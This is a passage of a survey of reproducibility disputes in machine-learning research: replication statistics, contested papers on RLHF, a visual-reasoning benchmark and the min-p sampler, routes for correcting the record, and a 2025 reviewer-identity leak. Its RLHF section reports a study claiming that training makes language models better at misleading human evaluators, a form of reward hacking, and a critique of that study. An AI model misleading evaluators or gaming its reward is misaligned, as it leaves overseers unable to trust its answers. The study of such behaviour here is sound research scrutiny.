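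| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| They replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| They did not reply | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| He did not contact them | 205 | 139 (68%) |

Help from authors may not explain the gap between 85% and 4%. Pineau and colleagues note that authors who knew their results would reproduce may have been more willing to help. They add that large replication studies in other disciplines did not find a similar benefit from involving the original authors.

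If replies made no difference, Raff would have reproduced the same 23 of these 50 papers without them. Selection alone would then have to explain why he received replies about 22 of the 23 reproducible papers (96%) but only 4 of the other 27 (15%). Authors' confidence in their results is unlikely to account for such a large difference, so the replies probably did help. But even moderate selection would make the true benefit smaller than it appears in the table. Raff also suggests that getting a reply may have motivated him to keep going.

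These results are now mainly of historical interest. Raff included only papers that proposed a new algorithm or method, which would leave out most studies of how an existing network works. He made all the attempts himself, and many of the papers described well-known algorithms that others had already reproduced. He was also unusually persistent, and one success took him four and a half years of intermittent work. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) uses his data to study how long a reproduction takes, not only whether it succeeds. On this view, a student's failure to reproduce a paper within a term shows that the work takes longer than a term and may be impossible.

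### Invited replications

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how small networks store more features than they have dimensions. One of its main results is a map of when a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or goes unrepresented. The team invited comments from outside researchers who had already discussed the early results with them, and published those comments with the paper. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported repeating several of the experiments. The Redwood researchers added that the map looked quite different with other activation functions. The same kind of change also mattered for the results on compression and grid cells.

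Invited checkers know the subject and can ask the authors about details, and readers see their results as soon as the paper appears. These commenters also worked for other organisations, two of them competitors of Anthropic, so they had little reason to flatter it. But the authors chose whom to invite, and readers cannot tell whether anyone declined or tried and gave up. In the student challenges, participants chose the papers, and the authors had no say in who tested them.

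Years after the original result, Bal (2026) independently reproduced the map in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The paper found that at high sparsity, where each feature is rarely active, part of the pattern is an artifact of how training converges.

### Why these studies do not give a failure rate

The verdicts above can't be used to estimate what percentage of interpretability claims fail. The four Amsterdam reports cover only three original papers, and students chose all three. They may have preferred papers with usable code and small experiments, which would make failures look too rare, or papers they already doubted, which would make failures look too common. None of the three papers makes a claim about circuits or sparse autoencoders, so the reports provide little evidence about the kinds of interpretability most often connected with safety.

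Larger samples have a different problem, which is that many attempts never lead to a report. Participants claimed 173 papers from NeurIPS 2019, about 12% of the 1,427 that Hicsonmez and colleagues say were accepted, but the organisers reviewed only 84 reports. Suppose each report covered a different paper and, to use an invented figure, 30% of them described a failure. The failure rate among all claimed papers could then be anywhere from 15%, if every missing attempt would have succeeded, to 66%, if every one would have failed. In 2022 the organisers also published only 45 of the 74 reports they received, choosing them for quality.

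Researchers who select papers more systematically also have to leave some out. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) selected 30 studies but excluded eight that required new data or special hardware. The result depends heavily on whether those eight count as failures.

Recruiting more volunteers would not remove selection bias, because volunteers choose which papers to reproduce. Participants in ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), who used coding agents, also picked their own papers. Estimating how often interpretability claims reproduce would require a random sample of interpretability papers, with the claims and the standard for success fixed before anyone ran the code.

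## How have disputes ended when readers found faults in released code?

The next three disputes concern a training method, a benchmark of visual puzzles and a technique for generating text, not interpretability. They are useful here because there is a record of how they unfolded and ended, which is unusual when somebody finds a fault in released code or data. In two of them, the critics had set out to build on the work and began to doubt it only while using it.

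### Does ordinary training teach models to mislead people?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at ICLR 2025, Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF can make a model better at convincing people it is right without making it right more often. They said this effect was unintended and emerged naturally from standard practice, whereas other researchers had built rewards that were meant to be exploited.

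Much of the paper's importance depends on whether standard RLHF teaches models to mislead, which would be a problem for every developer who uses it. If the effect requires a badly built experiment, the finding is mainly a warning about bugs.

The critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, began with an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They explain that they wanted to repeat the study with feedback from an AI system instead of people. They first ran the released code on one of the study's tasks, in which a model chooses between two answers to a question about a long story and argues for its choice. They reproduced the published pattern, known as reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

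An exact re-run would have stopped there and counted as a success. But the critics noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They then tested a pre-RLHF version of the model that Wen and colleagues had released, and it already chose B in 88.5% of cases. That made them suspicious enough to read the code closely.

Readers found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although Llama 2, the model in the experiment, can process 4,096. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

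The shortened stories left the model little room to improve by answering more questions correctly. If it had to guess on 87% of the questions and answered all the others correctly, its accuracy would be 0.13 + 0.87/2, or 56.5%. Wen and colleagues had reported a change in accuracy from about 52% to about 50%.

The critics then corrected the experiment. They gave both models the story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process far longer texts, and had the model reason step by step before answering. They also made some smaller fixes. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. Because they had changed several things at once, they ran an ablation, a test that undoes one change to see how much it mattered. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model.

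| | Story shortened, and hidden from the reward model | Story given to both models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward hacking; accuracy from about 52% to about 50% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning, smaller fixes | No reward hacking; accuracy barely above chance | No reward hacking; accuracy from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row is good evidence that the missing story mattered a great deal. With the same model and prompts, the model learned almost nothing from training when the story was missing, but learned to be right when it was restored. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their ablation contradicts this, because reward hacking had already disappeared in the bottom-left cell, where the information was still missing. The original result therefore seems to depend on the older model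 or the original prompts as well. Chandna and colleagues did not separate the effects of the model and the prompts, and Llama 2 could not have read the longer stories in full.

They also left much of the paper untested. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they applied their fixes to only one of the two reward models Wen and colleagues used for the story task. They inspected the code for a second task, in which models write programs, and found that it shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. They suspected that this limit might encourage dense programs that people find hard to check, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. Each corrected run on the story task took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and they could do only one run at a time.

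### The original authors' defence

Wen and colleagues did not accept that the experiment was faulty. In a reply that the critics published alongside an earlier version of their post, they said that popular software for reinforcement learning also truncates long texts, and that many companies cannot afford the computing power to avoid it. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human evaluators who have no time to check a long source. Earlier research on supervising AI systems had done something similar with the same stories. They described their experiment as a model organism, a system that researchers build to study a behaviour. They argued that intention is a matter of degree, but accepted that people could debate where to draw the line.

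People do judge answers without reading the sources, so the point about busy evaluators justifies hiding the story from the reward model, but it does not explain why the model in training should see a fragment too short to answer from. The critics add that judges in the earlier research had other information, and that Wen and colleagues had not mentioned either choice in the paper. Calling the experiment a model organism also fits poorly with the paper's original contrast between its own natural set-up and rewards designed to be exploited.

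The two sides are closer on the underlying risk. Chandna and colleagues think that training a model to please people clearly gives it an incentive to mislead them. They doubt only that this experiment shows how often the incentive leads models to do so in standard training.

They had sent the first author their initial results at least six months before they published, and sent more in June. They blame part of the delay on their small computing budget. They eventually released what they had, including in ICLR's blog post track, with the disagreement unresolved. Meanwhile, other researchers had been citing the paper as a natural example of a misaligned model.

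### A benchmark with errors in its answer key

The dispute over an Apple benchmark was much shorter. *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models that can read images also reason soundly about them. Each item paired a visual puzzle with a step-by-step solution containing exactly one error, and the model had to find the first wrong step. The researchers reported that models able to write plausible solutions often failed to locate simple mistakes. They posted the paper on 27 October 2025, while it was a submission to ICLR 2026.

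A reader, Lei Yang, challenged *PRISM-Bench* in a public comment on OpenReview. Another reader, writing on the benchmark's Hugging Face page, urged caution because of concerns about errors in its answer key, linked to Yang's comment and reported that the authors had withdrawn the paper from ICLR. Zhao mentions a second fault in a brief comment on an online forum, saying that the code passed models the location of the image file instead of the image.

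The authors confirmed the problem with the answer key. On 1 December they also withdrew the public preprint, explaining in a note that GPT had introduced hallucinations into the correct answers for the error-finding task. They did not mention the code in the note, so the report of that fault is second-hand.

Errors in the answer key would be damaging because they penalize correct answers. If a solution has a planted mistake in step four, but GPT accidentally introduced another in step two, a model that correctly picks step two gets no credit. If a fifth of the items had wrong answers in the key, a perfect model would score only 80%. Such errors tend to make good models look worse, which would favor the conclusion Qian and colleagues had drawn about the models. The image fault would also lower scores, since a model that receives only a file name has to guess, but Zhao does not say whether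 the published scores came from that version of the code.

The preprint was public for five weeks. The authors uploaded a revised version on 22 November and withdrew the preprint nine days later, so they apparently tried to save the paper for a while. Withdrawing the ICLR submission was fairly ordinary. ICLR counted 5,042 withdrawals that year, about 26% of valid submissions, and many of those authors had probably just received poor reviews. Qian and colleagues may have had other reasons for leaving the conference, but they cited the same kind of fault that readers had raised in their note on the preprint, so the public criticism probably contributed.

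### The min-p sampler

The third dispute has gone on longest and produced the most evidence, though most of the account comes from the critics. It concerns samplers, the rules for choosing each token when a language model writes. Basic sampling takes the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token, adjusts them by a temperature, and draws a token at random from the result. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a fixed share of the total probability.

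Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed a sampler called min-p in *Turning Up the Heat*. It drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a setting of 0.1, the cut-off is 5% when the top token has a probability of 50%, and 1% when the model is less certain and the top token has only 10%. The aim is to allow variety when many continuations are reasonable without letting nonsense through. The paper had the 18th-highest review scores at ICLR 2025, and the conference chose it for an oral presentation, which only about the top 1% of submissions receive.

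Both sides of the min-p dispute include people from the earlier disputes. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who proposed the information bottleneck theory with Tishby, co-wrote the min-p paper, and Rylan Schaeffer led the critiques of both grid cells and min-p. In his blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that a Stanford doctoral student had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to think that all samplers performed about equally well and that he could make any of them look best by choosing which results to present. Schaeffer offered to help him set up stronger comparisons.

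Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined all four kinds of evidence for min-p: human ratings, benchmark scores, judgements by a language model and user numbers.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that people had consistently rated min-p higher than top-p across all settings. The critics found in the released data that participants had also rated basic sampling. The paper did not mention those ratings, which made up a third of all the scores. Nguyen and colleagues had also pooled every setting into a single statistical test, including one where a poorly chosen top-p value lowered top-p's average. The critics instead ran twelve tests on the settings meant to produce varied text, where min-p was supposed to do best. The table gives the p-value for each test, which is the chance of seeing a lead at least as large as the one observed if min-p were no better.

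| Comparison | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, min-p against basic | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
| Quality, min-p against top-p | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Diversity, min-p against basic | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
| Diversity, min-p against top-p | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the twelve p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Twelve tests have a good chance of producing at least one false positive, so the critics also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Only one p-value is below 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

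These tests cannot support the critics' conclusion that min-p did not outperform the other samplers. Min-p had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, and a study of 53 people can easily miss a small advantage. However, the same people rated every sampler and each min-p score appears in two tests, so the twelve small leads are weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be. The ratings are compatible with a modest benefit but do not establish the consistent one that Nguyen and colleagues claimed.

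The check that took the most computing time concerned tuning. Researchers usually try several settings for a method and report the best result, so a method with more attempts has an advantage even if it is no better. Suppose every sampler's scores vary around the same average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of ten attempts will then beat a single attempt by about 3.1 points on average. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the samplers equal numbers of attempts on a set of school mathematics problems. They tested nine models at 31 temperatures, each before and after its final training stage, using about 6,000 processor-hours. The samplers' best scores were nearly the same.

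**Judgements by a language model.** Here the authors had tuned min-p about twice as much as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. They had also reported the higher of two available scores for min-p, 52.01 instead of 50.14, and the lower of two for top-p, 50.07 instead of 50.43. The critics are right that this choice of scores favoured min-p, but reporting the higher score for both would only have cut its lead from 1.94 points to 1.58. The lack of any margin of error is a bigger problem, because the published figures don't show whether a lead of either size is more than noise.

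**Adoption.** The reviewed version claimed that min-p was used in more than 54,000 GitHub repositories, with a total of 1.1 million stars (users' bookmarks). The critics added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got only 453,000. The authors explained that they had searched GitHub for "min-p", which also finds many unrelated projects. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair had cited adoption as a strength of the paper.

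### What the min-p authors changed

The critics met the authors twice, and the authors revised several parts of the work:

| Criticism | Response |
|---|---|
| A third of the human ratings were missing | Added them to a table in the final version, without revising the conclusions |
| The statistical test pooled unlike settings | Explained the test publicly and ran a new human study |
| Benchmark scores were equal after equal tuning | Pointed out that the critics had used the wrong prompt format for some models, and clarified the instructions |
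| The adoption figures were far too high | Removed them and cited the popularity of software that includes min-p |

The critics had copied the prompt format from the authors' notebook. The critics repeated the experiment with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now did better on two models. Contact between the two sides was useful here because the objection was specific and the critics could test it.

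The new human study did less to settle the dispute. The authors changed the sampler's implementation, the settings, the texts, the reading time and the rating form, so the study did not repeat the original. Schaeffer and colleagues report that min-p led only in conditions where it scored worse than it did at lower temperatures. Someone who wants the best text would therefore choose a lower temperature, where min-p had no clear advantage. Min-p might still help if a high temperature is needed for another reason, and the critics acknowledge weak evidence for that. The authors still reported a clear human preference for min-p in the abstract of a revised version.

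The timing of the changes also led to a dispute. The authors added the missing ratings on 15 March 2025, after the reviewers had finished. They acknowledged some of the changes in a public OpenReview comment that Schaeffer considers misleading and incomplete. He also objects that nobody reviewed the new material.

In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) reports that the critics then wrote to the ICLR program chairs, who told them to post a comment on OpenReview. The paper kept its oral presentation. Conferences rejected the critique more than once, and at ICML 2026 it went to an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct". Some reviewers had disliked its focus on one group's work, so the critics had added a second case and proposed general standards for evaluation, without success. Schaeffer and several colleagues had already argued for a conference track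 for refutations in a 2025 position paper.

This is one side's account, and the critics' tone may have hurt their case. Schaeffer now calls the adoption figures fabricated, whereas the 2025 paper called them unsubstantiated. The authors' explanation suggests a careless search, so "unsubstantiated" fits the evidence better.

The unresolved dispute also affected later research. Jiang and colleagues, who won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, used min-p to test whether a different sampler would make language models' answers less alike. It hardly helped, as 81% of pairs of answers were still more than 0.7 similar on their scale. They concluded that the remedy has to come from training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity. Jiang and colleagues' result still shows that min-p does not solve the problem, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about samplers in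 general than the one they drew.

### Why the outcomes differed

The timing of the criticism probably affected the outcomes. Qian and colleagues' submission was still under review, so they gave up only a chance of acceptance by withdrawing it. The other two groups already had accepted papers, and the ICLR chairs' answer to Schaeffer suggests that criticism after acceptance does not reopen a decision. Nguyen and colleagues were still preparing their final version when the critics approached them, so they could make corrections easily, but no reviewer had to decide whether those corrections went far enough.

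Whether a fault could be defended as a reasonable choice seems to have mattered more than whether a critic could demonstrate it in a few lines of code. In the RLHF dispute, the critics could point to a setting that limits the story's length and a function that leaves the story out of the reward model's prompt. Anyone can confirm both in minutes, and Wen and colleagues do not deny them but defend them as reasonable choices. An answer key with hallucinated answers cannot be defended this way, because its only purpose is to be correct.

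The min-p authors' responses follow the same pattern. They restored the missing ratings and removed the adoption figures, which they could hardly have defended once checked. They kept the conclusion that min-p is better, which depends on how much weight small differences deserve and which temperatures matter. The amount of work behind each criticism does not explain which ones they accepted. The critics found the missing ratings by opening a data file and could refute the adoption figures with a little arithmetic, while 6,000 processor-hours of experiments did not persuade the authors to change their main claim.

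Interpretability papers can contain both kinds of fault. If a script patches the neighbouring attention head by mistake, as in the landmark example, the authors have little choice but to correct it. If the prompts differ in country as well as city, the authors can reply that they never meant to separate the two. Authors who state such choices in the paper have less room to reinterpret them later. If Wen and colleagues had written that their reward model was not given the story, reviewers could have judged before publication whether this was standard practice.

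Three disputes are too few to establish any of this firmly, and public disputes are an unusual sample. Authors may fix a bug after a private email without leaving a public record, and readers who fail to reproduce a result and blame themselves don't leave one either. Schaeffer writes that after the critique of grid cells appeared, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had also failed to replicate the earlier work.

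## How can a disputed claim be corrected on the record?

A reader who finds a fault in a paper can affect whether a conference accepts the paper only by commenting during review. After that, critics can publish their own account, but in practice only the authors can change the paper.

| Route | Who judges the criticism | What it can change | Where people see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment during ICLR review | The area chair, then more senior chairs | The decision, and the paper if the authors revise it | On the paper's OpenReview page |
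| Comment after acceptance | Nobody | Nothing, unless the authors act | On the same page |
| Withdrawal | The authors | Ends the review, if it comes before the decision | On a public list of withdrawn papers |
| ICLR Blogposts track | The track's reviewers | Adds a reviewed critique | On the track's website |
| Rebuttal paper | Conference or journal reviewers | Adds a publication | Wherever people look for later work |
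| Forum or social-media post | Whoever replies | Nothing directly | Mainly among the writer's followers |

### Comments on the paper's own page

Under its 2027 rules, ICLR lets readers make a comment visible to everyone or only to the reviewers and chairs. Authors can upload a corrected paper until the discussion closes, but reviewers may ignore changes that depart far from the original. ICLR keeps the comments online even if it rejects the paper, so people can still read them if the authors submit it elsewhere.

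*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such comments carry little weight. Its main example is a dispute about model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) concluded from a theoretical analysis that one synthetic example per thousand can be enough to stop larger training sets from improving a model. During ICLR's review of that paper, Schaeffer commented that its authors had intentionally left out earlier work that contradicted them. By his group's account, the area chair rejected the paper but was overruled, and ICLR made it a Spotlight, a distinction for roughly the top 5% of submissions.

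The other side's version is available only second-hand. In *Almost rejected ICLR paper for "citation omission"*, a forum user called root summarises a Chinese news report from April 2025. According to this summary, all the reviewers liked *Strong Model Collapse*, and the area chair recommended rejection only because it did not cite a paper Schaeffer had co-written. The authors protested, and ICLR investigated and sided with the reviewers. Dohmatob accused Schaeffer of using a language model to generate the uncited paper from *Strong Model Collapse*. His co-author Julia Kempe said that Schaeffer's group had asked for feedback and used it without proper credit. Yann LeCun supported the authors, but he and some of them worked at Meta and New York University.

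The two groups also meant different things by "collapse". Dohmatob and colleagues meant a loss of performance caused by synthetic data, while Schaeffer's group meant a decline that continues over repeated rounds of training. A model's performance could drop without continuing to decline, so the earlier work did not necessarily contradict the new result. It was still relevant, and the authors could have cited it and explained the difference.

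This case is poor evidence that comments carry little weight. If the summary is right, the area chair sided with a public commenter against every reviewer. The chair may have noticed the omission independently, but Schaeffer had complained about it in the comment. Higher-ranking chairs then disagreed with the area chair. They may have ignored a valid objection, or they may have thought a missing citation did not justify rejection. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their anecdotes probably have two sides, but when they describe this one, they do not mention that Schaeffer had co-written the uncited work.

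Their only other example of a weak comment also concerned credit for earlier work. Andreas Kirsch posted it on a paper that was runner-up for a NeurIPS 2024 award. Neither example involves a reader who re-ran code and got a different result. Chairs might take such a comment more seriously because they could check it. The comment on Apple's visual-puzzle benchmark probably contributed to the authors' withdrawal.

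### After the decision

A comment posted after acceptance appears on the same page, but nobody is officially responsible for reading it. When the min-p critics wrote to the ICLR chairs, the chairs told them to post a comment. Journals can remove an accepted paper or attach a correction to it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove an accepted paper, and generally no way for authors or anyone else to attach a correction.

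Some papers need only an attached correction, not a refutation. A widely used OpenAI paper from 2020 gave a formula for how far a language model's answers shift when someone picks the best of several attempts. Other researchers later showed that the formula gives only an upper limit, not the exact value. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to work out how this affects the studies that used the formula. People who look it up in the 2020 paper should be able to see the correction there.

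Authors can also withdraw their work. ICLR gives them that right only until it announces its decision, and it keeps the withdrawn paper online with their names on it. Schaeffer and colleagues say that nothing can compel authors to withdraw a paper after acceptance, and that withdrawing one is unusual in machine learning even when authors admit a mistake.

### The ICLR Blogposts track

Since 2022 ICLR has also reviewed and published blog posts. ICLR's *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, which proposed the track, limited it to posts about papers already published at ICLR and barred people from writing about their own work or their institution's. The scope has since grown, and the 2025 call invited posts that highlight shortcomings of past work or discuss reproducibility. One post that year reassessed the best paper from another conference, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large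 Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, dealt with interpretability.

The conflict-of-interest rules in ICLR's 2026 call suit critiques fairly well. Writers must declare both positive and negative conflicts with the authors they discuss. If a writer works at the same institution as those authors, reviewers judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. Writers also may not use a post to advertise their own earlier publications. This would probably rule out a complaint like Schaeffer's about a missing citation, but it would not affect a post that re-runs somebody else's code.

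Schaeffer and colleagues do not discuss this track when they list the options open to critics, although four of their five additional examples of contested work are posts from it. They also write that machine-learning conferences have no clear place for such contributions, which overstates the gap because the track already offers review and a conference's name. But a post does not change the original paper, and a reader who finds the paper first may never see the post.

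### Rebuttal papers

A rebuttal can also go through ordinary review, as the critiques of the information bottleneck theory and of grid cells did. Agarwal and colleagues won a NeurIPS award for a 2021 rebuttal that re-evaluated more than 16 prominent reinforcement learning papers and found that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. Some of those papers were six years old by then, and Schaeffer and colleagues count the work done in the meantime among the harms of correcting the record so late.

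They say that most rebuttals are harder to publish. Reviewers may not care about the earlier paper, or may have connections to its authors. Kirsch had to argue forcefully with indifferent reviewers even at TMLR, which explicitly invites reproducibility studies. He also co-wrote the min-p paper, so at least one person on each side of that dispute has found it hard to publish a critique.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that smaller venues lack visibility, citing a 2019 exchange about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that these examples exploit real patterns in the data that people cannot see. Preetum Nakkiran replied with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal. His reply has 2% as many citations as the original paper.

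The figure means little without a comparison. Most people who cite a famous paper do so for background, so a reply would be cited less wherever it appeared. Nakkiran's title also includes the word "too", and if some adversarial examples are bugs and others are not, researchers can reasonably cite the original alone. A more informative test would compare citation ratios for rebuttals in *Distill* and at NeurIPS, allowing for how damaging each rebuttal was.

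### Forum and social-media posts

Anyone can post a criticism online within minutes, but some criticisms never appear anywhere else. One researcher found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned rival. He reported this on Twitter but never wrote it up as a paper, because he thought the field would not value one. Doc2Vec is a method for representing documents as numbers, and one of its two original authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, but readers would have to piece the story together from comments on several websites.

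Interpretability researchers rely heavily on forum posts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a LessWrong comment about the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. The commenter had applied causal scrubbing, a test that replaces activations wherever the proposed explanation implies the replacement should not matter. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, much less than Wang and colleagues' own measure had suggested. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the result. Someone may have explained it since, but a person reading the circuit paper would not know where to look.

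Researchers also used X to discuss the SAEs trained on random transformers. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote, "In fact, this experiment has been done at least 3 times!" If he meant training SAEs on random networks, several groups had run the same check without a shared record of the results.

Schaeffer and colleagues worry that online arguments favor the person with the most followers and turn into personal attacks. They also think authors have an unfair advantage, because authors can dismiss a criticism as unreviewed when their own paper was accepted by a conference.

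### A track for refutations

One proposed remedy is a "Refutations and Critiques" track at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, beginning with a pilot. Critics would submit a paper, reviewers would judge it under rules written for critiques, and the conference would link accepted critiques to the papers they discuss. Authors could also submit criticism of their own work. The proposal is modelled on the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which organisers created in 2021 because the main track gave people too little reason to do that work.

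Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" over "Reproducibility" for their proposed conference track because results can be reproducible even when their interpretation is misleading. Many interpretability disputes are of this kind. A critic could accept every measurement of an MLP in GPT-2 and still submit a paper disputing what they mean.

Reviewers would check whether the critique is correct and concerns a central claim, not a minor detail or a missing attribution. They would require a constructive tone, with no comments about the people behind the work. They would favour critiques that address influential papers and change what the field believes.

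The criticised authors would have a special role, but the proposal leaves much of it open. Reviewers might check that the authors know about the objections and have had a fair chance to answer. The authors could publish a response, as many journals allow, and there might be several rounds of exchange. Schaeffer and colleagues do not say how long the authors would have to reply or whether they would have any say in the decision. The authors could delay criticism of their work if they had no deadline, or block it if they had a vote.

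The proposal addresses two risks. The track could attract nit-picking, hostility or campaigns against well-known researchers, which the rules on tone and substance are meant to prevent. Refutations can also be wrong. Critics of the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere first reported that it did not protect networks against adversarial examples, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Review might catch some of these errors. It might also have improved the critique of the RLHF paper, because the critique's summary went further than its ablation supported.

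Good rebuttals can already get published, as the award for Agarwal and colleagues shows, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the existing routes are unreliable. They admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and they or their co-authors had criticised several of the papers they cite as flawed. The 2025 paper also came with a sample submission, the critique of min-p.

Two other difficulties seem more serious:

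- Conferences already lack qualified reviewers, which is one of the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues give for not trying to reform ordinary review. The new track would need reviewers from the same pool. Their task would be easier in one respect, since the critic would have spent months locating the fault and they would only have to verify it.
- Favouring critiques of influential papers would leave out many claims that matter for safety. A developer might rely on a little-cited paper about one SAE feature, and a critique of that paper would score poorly on significance.

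The track would not give conferences the power to change or retract a paper either. Its main practical advantage over the Blogposts track is the link from the original paper, which a conference could add without creating a new track.

The proposal appeared in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025. Li took it up in September 2025 in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, after finding critical errors in the proofs of two published statistics papers. Li suggests putting such a track on the preprint server arXiv. That would be quicker to set up, but arXiv does not peer-review papers, so the critiques would lack the independent judgement that the original proposal was meant to provide.

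No conference appears to have created a refutations track by late 2026. The closest is the reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026. The ICLR chairs announced new rules for 2027, but these limit how many papers people can submit.

### Continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues want a website where interpretability researchers can review work at any time. Their opening example is the dispute over how networks combine permutations. Users would post results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication or one extra ablation, with the code. They could comment on a single plot, and the site would record who contributed what so that people could build a reputation by checking claims.

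The site's most distinctive feature is a map of what each claim depends on. A user could open a claim, see the experiments and assumptions behind it, and open those in turn. If someone showed an assumption was false, the site would mark the claims that rest on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. For example, the error that Tanyel and Ayvaz reported in the code of the CausalGym benchmark would trigger a warning to everyone relying on the affected scores.

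Automatic warnings would also spread mistakes. The first refutation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere was mistaken, and such warnings would have cast doubt on every claim built on that defence until the refutation's authors corrected it. Lan and colleagues therefore treat any score as a suggestion for people to check.

The site would be faster than a refutations track and could hold results too small for a paper, but nobody would issue a verdict. Lan and colleagues say it would complement peer review, not replace it. The site probably would not have resolved the permutation dispute, which took a new theory and a new kind of proof to settle. It would be more useful for cases like the LessWrong comment, where someone has a puzzling number and needs help interpreting it.

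The site has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on having them. Researchers already post on LessWrong and X because other researchers read those sites. A new site would have to attract those readers or, more realistically, collect and link to discussions held elsewhere.

### The leak of November 2025

Lan and colleagues suggest that reviewers on their site could verify their identities with an OpenReview profile while staying anonymous to the public. Somebody would have to store the reviewers' names securely, which OpenReview failed to do in 2025.

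ICLR learned of the flaw on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then somebody had collected the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 papers, about 45% of the conference. ICLR also received reports that people might have been exploiting the flaw since 11 November, the day the public discussion opened. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers stopped all editing of reviews on the afternoon of 27 November. They froze public comments the next morning, after finding that someone was using them to name reviewers.

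The ICLR schedule for that year had the discussion continuing until 3 December, so readers with a failed re-run to report, on any paper, lost about five days in which to post it. When the organisers reset the reviews, they also undid any score that a reviewer had lowered because of an earlier comment. The new area chairs could still read the discussion, but had to estimate how it would have ended.

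ICLR reports in its review of the process that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the chairs gave proper weight to public criticism, because an average over 13,763 decisions would hardly change if they had ignored such criticism in a few dozen cases.

The organisers had good reason to act, since people were using the comment threads to expose reviewers. Requiring outsiders to sign their comments had not prevented this. An older, undated ICLR page shows that outsiders could once comment anonymously, which made it safer for a junior researcher to criticise a senior one. The current rule removes that protection, but a determined abuser can still open an account.

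The same flaw exposed people at other conferences. The Association for Computational Linguistics threatened to ban people for several years if they misused the leaked names, and NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* warned against sharing them. NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* (2025) called OpenReview the backbone of the conference's peer review and announced a donation. ICML doubled its donation to pay for more staff, security audits and rewards for people who report bugs.

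More money should make another leak less likely, but critics would still have no alternative when a conference closes its threads. They can protect their evidence by keeping the code and output in a public repository and linking to it from the comment, though they cannot make an area chair read it there. ICLR has kept public comments for 2027 but shortened the discussion from about three weeks to two, so critics will have less time even if the threads stay open.

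## Can AI agents do the re-running?

The critics of the RLHF paper and of min-p spent months on their checks. A coding agent could now do much of that work in days. Agents can already run released code when the code is sound. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *RECLAIM* that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun the code of papers already known to be reproducible. Showing that a paper is wrong is harder, because the agent first has to rule out its own mistakes.

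### How MechEvalAgent checks a project

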